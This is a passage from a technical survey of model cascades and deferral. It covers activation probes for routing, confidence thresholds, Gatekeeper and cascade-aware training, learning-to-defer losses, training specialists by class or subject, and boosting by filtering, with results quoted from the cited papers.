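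### Reading the model's activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers at every layer, called activations. To build a probe, Lugoloobi and colleagues run the model on the question alone and record the activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. They fit a linear classifier that predicts from these activations whether the model's answer will be right. They repeat this for every layer and position, and keep the combination that does best on validation data.

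For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.85. A classifier that used only the question's words reached 0.76, and one that used only the question's length reached 0.68.

Probes seem to work less well for models that reason at length. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probes' average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This average exaggerates the decline because a third of its weight comes from 30 competition problems on which the high-effort model made only one or two errors. The AUROC stayed near 0.85 on MATH at every effort level, but it fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from a school competition, so some of the decline is real.

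The school competition also supplied data on how hard students found each problem. A probe predicted this difficulty (rank correlation 0.83–0.87) better than it predicted how often the model itself succeeded (0.40–0.64). The model wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, including ones it could solve reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor predictor of error.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose among five candidates: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-20b at three effort levels. Each candidate has its own probe. The system, which is a router rather than a cascade, picks the candidate whose predicted chance of success, minus a penalty for cost, is highest. Results on MATH were as follows.

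| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probes, moderate charge for cost | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probes, no charge for cost | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Oracle | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The headline saving of 70% is relative to the high-effort model. Compared with the medium-effort model, the probes were 0.7 points more accurate but cost 7% more. On AIME 2025, the probes matched the best model's 93.3% at 37% lower cost, but that test has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper. In a two-model version, the probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B decides whether to call gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. This version matched the larger model's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

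A probe may need retraining for each new kind of question. A probe trained on MATH for the distilled model had an AUROC of 0.74 on MATH but 0.52 on GSM8K, which is close to guessing. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AUROC of the MATH-trained probe dropped less, from 0.85 to 0.72.

Warren and Dras examine the small model's activations after it has answered. They take the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into probabilities and apply it to earlier layers too. This gives a rough probability for each answer option at each depth, which shows how early an option took the lead and whether it stayed ahead. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, takes all these numbers as input. On yes/no questions, the method's gain over random deferral, measured as area under the deferral curve, was 0.025, compared with 0.012 for the usual threshold. On a set of common-sense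 questions, the gain was 0.054, compared with 0.038.

Their system can also add a forecast of the large model's confidence, made by the separate model described earlier. To train this forecaster, they ran LLaMA-2 70B once on part of the data and sorted its answers into ten bins by entropy. The forecaster learned to predict, from the question text alone, the large model's accuracy in that question's bin. On MMLU, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.724 for whether the large model would be right. They were poorly calibrated, but the random forest could still use them. A quarter of the training data gave almost the same deferral performance. On the yes/no questions, even the large model's real confidence did not improve on the small model's layers alone. The large and small models came from the same family, so these results may not carry over to models from different families.

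### One threshold for different kinds of output

Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, studied a cascade at Amazon that fills in product details such as material or weight. The model must give a value or abstain when none applies. The first stage is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, and the second is a much larger Qwen3 model without that fine-tuning. The confidence score is the average token log-probability, excluding fixed formatting tokens.

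The score was somewhat better at finding wrong values (AUROC 0.743) than wrong abstentions (0.715). The top band of confidence scores contained 47% of the wrong abstentions and 75% of the right ones. The differences among kinds of value were larger, with an AUROC of 0.86 for numbers but only 0.72 for free text. A single threshold of −0.05 would defer about 14% of the yes/no values but 48% of the text values.

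In the table, precision is the share of the values the system gives that are right, and recall is the share of the true values that it recovers. Cost is relative to that of the small model.

| Policy | Deferral rate | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 1.0 | 79.13% | 90.19% |
| Large model alone | – | 19.8 | 75.53% | 67.72% |
| One threshold for all outputs | 28.4% | 6.3 | 81.23% | 84.80% |
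| One threshold for values, keep all abstentions | 26.4% | 6.0 | 81.65% | 84.65% |
| A threshold per kind of value, keep all abstentions | 19.3% | 4.6 | 81.46% | 86.23% |

Keeping the abstentions reduced deferrals only a little, because few of them fell below the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each kind of value appears to save more, but the table has no result for one shared threshold at a deferral rate of 19.3%. With separate thresholds, precision was already 80.89% at a rate of 10.9%, so some of the saving may come from deferring less. All the cascades had lower recall than the small model alone, because the large model abstains more often.

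Ordinary fine-tuning had already improved both the small model's accuracy and its error detection. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC for detecting wrong values was 0.626 and its precision was 68.78%. Training that targets confidence directly does not always improve both.

### Gatekeeper

Rabanser and colleagues start with a small model that already performs its task and fine-tune it with a loss called Gatekeeper. In each batch of $N$ examples, the loss treats those the model currently gets right differently from those it gets wrong:

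$$L = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{right}} -\log p_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, U)$$

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the correct answer $y_i$ rises. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every answer the same probability. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

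Suppose the blurry photograph from the first section, with probabilities of 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "fox" and 0.090 for "dog", shows a fox. Cross-entropy would give a loss of 1.41 and raise the probability of "fox". Gatekeeper gives a loss of 0.27, before weighting, and pushes all three probabilities towards one third. The model learns to be unsure about such photographs rather than to label them "fox". If later training changes its answer to "fox", the example moves to the first sum.

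For language models, the loss applies the same test to each token. After fine-tuning, the cascade uses an ordinary confidence threshold.

The experiments covered four sets of images, several sets of questions for Gemma 2B with Gemma 7B as the second stage, and tasks that combine images and text. The score, as described earlier, was the share of the oracle's advantage over random deferral that the cascade achieves. Rabanser and colleagues report improvements by a factor of 2 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and by factors of 7 and 10 on the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science questions. They give "0.72x" for CIFAR-100, which presumably means 72% better. The large factors on ARC partly reflect a very weak baseline, because the score cannot exceed 1 and a tenfold improvement therefore means that the untuned model achieved at most a tenth of the oracle's advantage.

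Low values of $\alpha$ gave the best deferral scores but consistently reduced the small model's accuracy. High values preserved accuracy or raised it slightly, but improved deferral less. The researchers describe the small model as unlearning the harder part of the data.

Suppose the first stage has an accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.80, and the second stage has an accuracy of 0.92. If fine-tuning lowers the first stage's accuracy to 0.80, the formula given earlier for the gain over random deferral implies that its AUROC must rise to about 0.90 to keep the system's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, unchanged. This assumes that the score predicts the second stage's errors no better than before. A higher AUROC therefore does not by itself show that the cascade has become more accurate.

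### Cascade-aware training

In Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, the small model stops spending effort on tokens that neither model can predict. The loss for an answer is

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \Big( w \log p_S(y_i) + (1-w) \sum_{v} p_L(v) \log p_S(v) \Big)$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the small and large models' probabilities for the next token, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The first term rewards the small model for predicting the correct token $y_i$, and the second rewards it for imitating the large model, with $w$ setting the balance. Without $m_i$, this is a standard training loss. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if either model's most likely token is correct and 0 otherwise, so the small model learns nothing from tokens that both models get wrong.

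The researchers tested this with two of Google's PaLM 2 models. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the masked loss with $w = 1$ raised accuracy by about 2 points with the same amount of compute. At a fixed accuracy of 86–87%, the cascade deferred about 13% fewer inputs, though the paper's estimates of the compute saved range from 13% to 50%.

All of the gain came from inputs that the small model kept, while the deferred inputs contributed as much as before. On one SuperGLUE task, the small model was better even when it answered every input. On another, it was no better overall, and the gain appeared only when the cascade deferred some inputs. In translation, the masked loss also improved the small model on its own, perhaps because the tokens that both models get wrong include many errors in the training data. Cascade-aware training thus largely avoided Gatekeeper's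 loss of accuracy, but it does not directly lower confidence on wrong answers as Gatekeeper does.

### Learning to defer

Gatekeeper does not take into account which inputs the second stage gets right. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the first stage to minimise the errors of the whole system, as the optimal deferral rule does, and called this learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is weak on unpigmented tumours, but it should still answer if the doctor who receives the deferred cases is even weaker on them.

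It is hard to train on a count of errors directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace it with a smooth surrogate loss. They give a classifier with $K$ classes one extra output, "defer", and apply softmax to all $K+1$ scores. If $q_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $q_\perp$ the probability of "defer", the loss on one example is

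$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp$$

where $m$ is the second stage's answer and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. When the second stage is wrong, only the first term remains, and the model learns the correct class as usual. When it is right, the model also learns to defer.

Averaged over many examples like $x$, the first term gives each class $k$ a weight equal to its probability $\eta_k(x)$ of being the correct label, and the second gives "defer" a weight equal to $\eta_2(x)$, the chance that the second stage is right. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities are proportional to these weights, which sum to $1 + \eta_2(x)$:

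$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{1 + \eta_2(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{\eta_2(x)}{1 + \eta_2(x)}$$

So "defer" has the highest score exactly when the second stage is more likely to be right than the best class, which is the optimal rule when deferral carries no penalty. In the earlier specialist example, the first stage had a 0.55 chance of being right on input A and the specialist had 0.95, so the best class scores 0.28 and "defer" scores 0.49. On input B the chances were 0.40 and 0.20, so the best class scores 0.33 and "defer" scores 0.17. The model therefore defers A and keeps B. No confidence threshold could do this, because the first stage is more confident on A than on B.

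The methods now differ in what they teach the first stage from the same example or token.

| First stage | Second stage | Gatekeeper | Cascade-aware training | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer and "defer" |
| Right | Wrong | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Uniform probabilities | Correct answer | Correct answer and "defer" |
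| Wrong | Wrong | Uniform probabilities | Nothing | Correct answer |

Joint training helps most when the first stage is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag simulated data with two groups, where the second stage could classify one group well and the first stage could only draw a straight boundary. Training the first stage alone produced a boundary that suited neither group. The researchers added a weight to the loss for examples the second stage gets right, with lower values making those examples count less. At a weight of zero, the system was 6.4 points more accurate than one with separately trained parts, but at weights of 0.5 and 1 it was no better.

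On CIFAR-10 photographs, with an artificial expert that could identify only some of the classes, joint training beat separate training by 1.0 point on average. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training. The paper attributes this partly to needing one network instead of two. A model trained with a version of the loss from *Predict Responsibly* never learned to defer in this experiment, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell to zero while the expert's loss stayed constant.

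In a test with simulated human annotators, joint training scored 96.3% and separate training 95.1%. But the joint system deferred 48% of images and the separate one 21%, so part of the gain came from extra human work, which the loss did not penalise.

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026), reviewing earlier work, explains that adding a cost for each deferral also makes the classifier underfit, meaning that it fails to learn even the patterns in its training data. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss shows why. It weights each option by the largest cost of any option minus that option's own cost. Suppose there are 100 classes, a deferral costs 0.1, and the second stage is wrong. Deferring then costs 1.1, a wrong class costs 1 and the correct class costs 0. The correct class gets a weight of 1.1, and each of the 99 wrong classes gets 0.1, or 9.9 in total. At the optimum, the correct class has a probability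 of only 0.10. It still ranks first in theory, but with limited data the model more easily confuses it with another option.

The guarantee that the loss leads to the optimal rule also assumes a model that can represent any function, which a small first stage cannot. A more useful guarantee would be that training finds an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule whenever the first stage can represent one. The surrogate loss lacks this property, according to later work that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses that satisfy both guarantees. Remedies for the underfitting include a loss that removes the unwanted weight on wrong classes and a post-hoc rule of the kind described earlier.

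## How are training sets chosen for specialists in a class or subject?

Retraining the first stage can improve the choice of inputs to defer, but a deferral corrects an error only if the second stage gets the input right. An engineer training a specialist for the second stage has to decide which classes or subjects it should cover and how much other data to train it on.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained 61 specialists on JFT, a Google collection of 100 million photographs with 15,000 labels. Each specialist covered 300 classes. Google had trained its generalist for about six months, and training several more like it would have taken years. Each specialist took a few days, and they could all train at the same time because none depended on another.

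### Building and running a specialist

Hinton and colleagues began by finding groups of classes that the generalist tended to predict together. For example, a photograph of a viaduct may raise the probability of "suspension bridge" as well as that of "viaduct". For every pair of classes, they computed the covariance of the two probabilities across many images, which is high when the two rise and fall together. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, to the columns of the resulting table of covariances. The method needs no correct labels, because it uses only the generalist's predictions. One group contained several kinds of bridge, viaducts and chimneys, and another contained tea parties, Easter and bridal showers.

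Each specialist started from the generalist's weights, so it did not have to learn basic visual features again. Half of its training examples came from its 300 classes, and the other half were a random sample of the remaining images. The researchers merged the other 14,700 classes into a single "dustbin" class, so the specialist had 301 possible answers. The dustbin class lets a specialist reject inputs from outside its subject, which the dog specialist described earlier could not do.

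At run time, the generalist classifies the image first, and the system then runs every specialist whose group contains the generalist's most probable class. This choice ignores the generalist's confidence, so a specialist may run even when that confidence is high. If the generalist misclassifies a viaduct as a castle, the bridge specialist runs only if its group also contains "castle".

The generalist's answer still counts after the hand-over. The system searches for a single set of probabilities $q$ over all classes that is as close as possible to the generalist's probabilities $p^g$ and to the probabilities $p^m$ of each active specialist $m$, by minimising

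$$\mathrm{KL}(p^g \,\|\, q) + \sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p^m \,\|\, q)$$

For each specialist, the comparison uses the total probability that $q$ gives to the classes in that specialist's dustbin. Suppose the generalist gives "viaduct" 0.40, "suspension bridge" 0.35 and everything else 0.25, while a specialist in these two classes gives them 0.20 and 0.60 and gives its dustbin 0.20. With only one active specialist, the minimizing $q$ is the average of the two models' probabilities, which gives "viaduct" 0.30, "suspension bridge" 0.475 and everything else 0.225. The answer therefore changes from "viaduct" to "suspension bridge". With several overlapping specialists there is no general formula, so the researchers found $q$ separately for each image by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search.

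### Correcting for the skewed sample

A specialist that trains on a half-and-half mix learns that its own classes are far more common than they are. Call its classes $S$ and the dustbin classes $B$. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image $x$ belongs to $S$:

$$\frac{P(S \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(x \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(B)}$$

The skewed sample changes only the last factor. The first factor stays the same because the images from each of the two groups are still a random sample of that group. If all 15,000 classes are equally common, the specialist's 300 classes make up 2% of the data, and the true value of the last factor is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. In the training mix it is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the specialist's odds in favour of its own classes are 49 times too high.

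In a softmax, the odds between two classes are $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. Adding $\ln 49 \approx 3.89$ to the dustbin score divides the odds of each special class against the dustbin by 49 and leaves the odds among the special classes unchanged. If an uncorrected specialist gives its special classes a total probability of 0.9, the correction lowers their odds against the dustbin from 9:1 to 9:49 and their total probability to 0.16.

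Hinton and colleagues describe the correction as adding "the log of the proportion by which the specialist class is oversampled". This is right if "oversampled" means relative to the other images, because the training mix draws each special image 49 times as often as each other image. Another natural reading is the rise in the special classes' share of the data from 2% to 50%, but that is a factor of 25, and $\ln 25$ is only 3.22. It leaves out the fall in the dustbin's share from 98% to 50%, a factor of 1.96, so the odds of a special class would remain almost twice as high as they should be.

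The correction uses 2% even though far more than 2% of the images that reach the specialist belong to its classes. The generalist selects images by their content, which doesn't change the chance that a particular image shows a bridge.

### What the specialists added

The 61 specialists raised accuracy on JFT from 25.0% to 26.1%, a relative improvement of 4.4%. The next table, which omits some rows, breaks down the gain by how many specialists covered the correct class.

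| Specialists covering the correct class | Test images | Additional right answers | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,037 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 141,993 | 1,421 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 67,161 | 1,572 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 38,801 | 1,124 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 16,474 | 561 | 11.1% |
| 10 or more | 9,082 | 324 | 14.1% |

Together, the specialists had room for 18,300 classes, more than enough for all 15,000. But their classes overlapped, and 52% of the test images belonged to classes that no specialist covered. On the other 48%, accuracy rose by about 2 points.

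Hinton and colleagues found it encouraging that the gain grows with the number of specialists. But they did not test the same classes with different numbers of specialists, and classes in many groups may differ from the others in ways that also affect the gain. One such difference may be how well the generalist already recognised them. If the 25.0% applies to the same test images, the published counts imply that the generalist alone was right on about 30% of the images in covered classes and about 20% of those in uncovered ones. The specialists therefore mostly covered classes on which the generalist was already better than average. This is probably because the generalist seldom gives much probability to the classes it recognises worst, so their covariances are close to zero and give the clustering little information.

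### Overfitting and soft targets

In the half-and-half mix, half of the specialist's training examples come from just two per cent of JFT, or two million images, so the specialist tends to memorise them. Making the network much smaller would reduce this overfitting, but Hinton and colleagues argue that it would also lose the useful features that come from modelling all the other classes. The JFT experiments instead used early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised too much.

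"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" proposes soft targets as a better remedy. A soft target is the full set of probabilities from an already trained model, which the new model learns to match. An ordinary label, or hard target, gives only the correct class, but the probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. In the paper's example, a model is very unlikely to label a photograph of a BMW "garbage truck", but far less likely to label it "carrot".

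These probabilities are often too small to influence training, so the researchers divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the first section, the scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "fox" and "dog" gave probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. At a temperature of 4, the same scores give 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The new model uses the same temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

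The main evidence comes from a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters, tested on how often it correctly labels short slices of sound.

| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, hard targets | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% of the data, hard targets | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% of the data, soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard targets, the recogniser severely overfitted the small sample and reached 44.5% test accuracy even with early stopping. With soft targets, it needed no early stopping and came within 2 points of the full-data result. The soft targets came from a model trained on all the data, so they passed on some of what it had learned from the other 97%. A specialist would be in the same position, with a generalist trained on the whole collection as its teacher.

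The researchers planned to drop the dustbin class and let each specialist choose among all 15,000 classes. Each specialist would learn its own classes from labels and the rest from the generalist's soft targets. The researchers were still exploring this approach when they published, and they reported no results for it.

An experiment on handwritten digits supports both soft targets and the score correction. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a larger network's soft targets, but left out every image of a 3. The small network got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. After they raised its score for "3" by a constant 3.5, it got only 14 wrong. The network had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to other digits, and most of its errors on threes before the correction came from a score that was too low. The researchers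 chose the 3.5 using the test set, so the result is slightly optimistic.

### Other ways of grouping classes

With labelled images, an engineer can group classes by the generalist's mistakes. Warde-Farley, Rabinovich and Anguelov compared this with a label-free method in *Self-Informed Neural Network Structure Learning* (2014), using a version of JFT with 17,000 classes. On 9 million held-out images, they counted how often each class appeared among the generalist's top 100 predictions for images of each other class. The label-free method counted how often two classes appeared in the top 100 together. They then applied spectral clustering, which treats classes as points joined by links of varying strength and cuts the weak links.

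Their specialists were small extra branches inside the generalist, each connected only to the classes in one group. The researchers froze the generalist's existing weights and trained only the branches and the final layer. All the branches run on every image, so there is no deferral, but they are small enough to add little compute.

| Network | Average precision | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone | 36.80% | 1.000× |
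| 6 branches, groups from labelled mistakes | 39.41% | 1.026× |
| 6 branches, random groups | 32.97% | 1.026× |
| 13 branches, groups from predictions alone | 38.07% | 1.053× |
| 13 branches, random groups | 32.13% | 1.053× |

Random groups of classes made the network worse than the generalist, so the gain depends on grouping the right classes together. Warde-Farley and colleagues conclude that labels give a significant advantage, but the methods with and without labels also used different numbers of branches. The method with labels beat random groups of the same number and size by 6.4 points, and the method without labels beat them by 5.9.

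Arnold's *A Greedy Algorithm to Cluster Specialists* (2018) compared four clustering methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best, greedy pairs, starts each group with two classes that the generalist often confuses and keeps adding pairs, so a class can belong to several groups. On CIFAR-100 it reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for k-means and 58.3% for spectral clustering. But Arnold held back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to measure the confusions, and a generalist trained on all 50,000, with mirrored copies added, reached 67.8%. The mirrored copies account for some of that difference, since the specialists trained without them. Still, holding back images for clustering lowers accuracy when the training set is small.

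### Dividing text by subject

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so engineers divide the training text by subject or by similarity. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple used k-means on text embeddings to sort a large collection of web text into 16 clusters. They trained one model on the whole collection, made 16 copies, and continued training each copy on a single cluster.

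The main decision in this design is when to split. A token of shared training helps with all 16 clusters, while a token of specialised training helps with only one, but usually helps more. Let $L$ be the loss summed over all clusters, $D$ the number of shared tokens, and $D'$ the number of further tokens for each of the $K$ copies. The total budget is $D + KD'$, so each extra token of budget gives every copy only $1/K$ of a token. Splitting starts to pay when

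$$\frac{1}{K}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial D'}\right| > \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\right|$$

With 16 clusters, specialised tokens must therefore reduce the loss more than 16 times as fast as shared ones. Seto and colleagues found that if a large budget remains, a longer shared phase gives a better final result than splitting as soon as this condition holds.

One experiment illustrates the role of similarity with a small model that memorises two invented phone books. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When the books had half or none of their entries in common and the budget was limited, recall was best with 20–40% of training shared and fell towards zero as the shared phase grew longer. The model was too small to hold both books, so it needed to split into two.

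For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion training tokens, a formula fitted to smaller runs gave 340 billion tokens as the best length for the shared phase. That left about 24 billion to train each specialist copy. The copies had lower perplexity than a single model trained on mixed text with the whole budget, which means they predicted the next token better. Perplexity was 4.85 instead of 5.76 on legal texts and 7.81 instead of 8.14 on mathematics problems, and it was 9.33% lower on average over five subjects. Accuracy on question-answering tests was 1.5–2% higher.

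In other runs with models of this size, splitting at the start was much worse than never splitting. With short shared phases, 4 clusters worked better than 16 or 64, but 16 did as well as 4 when the shared phase was longer. The system picks a copy based on the first 32 tokens of a document, and this choice matches the one based on the whole document 88% of the time.

### How much general data a specialist needs

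The Apple specialists trained only on their own clusters after the split. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tested a modern counterpart of the half-and-half mix. They extended a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model with specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. One version of each specialist trained only on examples from its own subject, and another also trained on the general examples used to train the original model. The original model averaged 31.3 across seven categories of test.

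| Specialist | Own subject, subject data only | Own subject, general data added | Average, subject data only | Average, general data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.9 | 25.8 | 36.8 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 28.2 | 37.2 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 31.9 | 35.6 |

Adding general data to the training set lowered the safety specialist's score in its own subject by 2.3 points and the code specialist's by 0.7, but raised the mathematics specialist's by 8.3. On chat tests, the original model scored 48.9, the mathematics specialist trained without general data scored 15.7, and the one trained with it scored 40.9.

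*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a similar pattern among five specialists that work with images and text. Each was the best of the five in its own subject and weaker in other subjects. The two strongest overall had trained on several subjects before their final training in their own subject.

### What specialists lose outside their subject

Kumaresan (2026) measured these losses directly in *KALAVAI*. Kumaresan trained three copies of an early checkpoint of Pythia-410M, a small open model, for 2,000 steps each, one on code, one on science and one on fiction. Kumaresan then trained a simple router for 500 steps on mixed text to weight the three models' outputs for each token. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

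| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| One model, 6,000 steps on all three | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |
| All three specialists with router | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |

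Specialists did worse than the model they started from in five of the six cases outside their subjects, and the fiction specialist was practically unchanged on science. These losses grew steadily during training, while the specialists kept improving in their own subjects. The losses were at most 0.09, compared with gains of 0.21 to 0.75, but 2,000 steps is a short training run. A confidence threshold fails under these conditions because the second stage's accuracy varies greatly with the kind of input. The router avoided the problem here by giving nearly all the weight to the right specialist.

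Too much specialisation also hurts the combined system. With no layers frozen, the combined model's improvement over the starting model peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps of specialist training and fell to 14.7% after 20,000. When the first four layers were frozen, so that the specialists continued to share them, the improvement after 20,000 steps was 17.0%.

A specialist trained on too little data can do worse in its own subject than the model it started from. In an experiment with 20 specialists, the dialogue and instructions specialists each had fewer than 300 passages of training text, and their losses in their own subjects were 24% and 13% higher than the starting model's. The router still sent them most of the relevant text, 97% for dialogue and 89% for instructions. It could not choose the starting model instead. Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem by always including the generalist.

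### When combining specialists pays

Kumaresan fits a formula for the gain from combining specialists. It uses each specialist's reduction in loss in its own subject, as a percentage of the starting model's loss, and calls the average of these reductions divergence:

$$\text{gain} \approx 0.82 \times \text{divergence} - 2.72$$

The gain is the combined model's percentage improvement over the best single specialist. The formula predicts no gain when the average reduction is below about 3.3%. For the three specialists above, the reduction was 15.65%, the predicted gain was 10.1% and the actual gain was 7.7%.

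The formula is based on only six experiments, and the slope could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.35 and 1.28. The later 20-specialist system gained 16.7%, while the formula predicted 10.1%. Much of this difference comes from the baseline, because a specialist in one of twenty subjects does poorly on the other nineteen, so almost any sensible combination will beat it.

It is harder for the combined model to beat a single model trained on all the data for the same total number of steps. Its advantage over that baseline was 0.47% with Pythia-410M, 0.34% with a model of 1 billion parameters, and 1.78% for specialists in medicine, law and patents. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, about as many as the three specialists together, did better than the combined model, with an average loss of 2.143. Running all three specialists also took nearly three times as long as running one.

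Combining separately trained specialists adds little accuracy when one organisation can pool all the data and train a single model. Kumaresan argues for it because hospitals or language communities could contribute specialists without sharing their texts. The gains were also largest where the starting model was weakest, as on Yoruba, where perplexity fell from 41.9 to 7.7.

Morrison and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. They combined their four specialists and the original model as five experts in one network and trained a small router on 5% of the examples. The combined model averaged 49.1. Retraining a single model on all the new fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data gave 47.8, or 50.5 when they also repeated an earlier stage of training on subject texts. The main advantage of separate specialists was easier maintenance. When the researchers replaced the code specialist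 with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points.

The researchers also tried averaging the weights of separately trained models, which gives one model of the original size. The averaged model scored 36.9 after short training, but after longer training that included subject texts it scored 6.5 and hardly functioned. They suggest that the longer training had made the models' weights too different to average.

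### Folding specialists back into one model

If one model could learn the skills of all the specialists, a system would not have to choose among them at run time. Hinton and colleagues had left this open, and several groups now do it with on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own answer to a question, and the specialist for that subject supplies soft targets for each token of the answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way, in subjects including mathematics, web search and safety. The method uses the student's own answers because, according to the report, a student trained only on specialists' answers gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes.

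When several specialists teach one student, feedback from one can outweigh feedback from the others. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student with several teachers did no better than a student with only the best of them. Feedback from the instruction-following specialist varied several times as much as feedback from the mathematics specialist, and it dominated the training. Scaling each subject's feedback according to its spread improved the student, mainly by reducing the effect of the instruction-following feedback.

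Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, train a student model on questions that a specialist got right and the original model got wrong. The student starts from the average of the weights of the original model and six specialists. Every specialist has equal weight in the loss, however long its answers are, and a frozen copy of the starting model serves as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. The original model scored 70.1 on average, the specialists 73.7 in their own subjects and the final student 73.6, so the student recovered 97% of the specialists' gain. The best method of merging weights recovered 42%, and the strongest earlier distillation method recovered 80%.

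## Can specialists be trained on the inputs the first stage finds hard?

An engineer can train the second stage on exactly the inputs that the first stage defers. Choosing training data by class or subject does not account for which inputs reach the second stage. The idea of training on deferred inputs goes back to a theorem about learning algorithms.

### Boosting by filtering

In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that any learning algorithm that reliably does slightly better than guessing can be used to build a highly accurate one. His method trains three learners on a yes/no problem. The first trains on random examples. The second trains on a mix in which the first learner got half the examples right and half wrong. The third trains only on examples on which the first two disagree. On a new input, the method uses the first two learners' answer if they agree and the third learner's answer if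 they don't.

The second learner's training set needs the half that the first learner got right, because a set containing only the first learner's mistakes would teach the second to give the opposite answer every time. In the mixed set, the first learner's answers are right exactly half the time, so copying or reversing them does no better than chance, and the second learner has to learn something the first did not.

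If each of the three learners has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ on its own training mix, the combined error rate is at most $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 2.8%. Three learners with independent mistakes would have the same error rate under majority vote, but Schapire's guarantee doesn't assume independence. The condition is hard to meet because the second and third learners must reach 10% error on much harder examples.

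The third learner is similar to the second stage of a cascade. It runs only on inputs that a test selects, and the same test selects its training inputs.

*Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm* describes the first practical version of boosting, which Drucker, Schapire and Simard built to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. They had 9,709 images for training and 2,007 separate images for testing.

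| System | Test error | Share to reject for 1% error on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Second network alone | 5.8% | – |
| Third network alone | 16.9% | – |
| First and second, outputs added | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| All three, outputs added | 3.6% | 6.6% |

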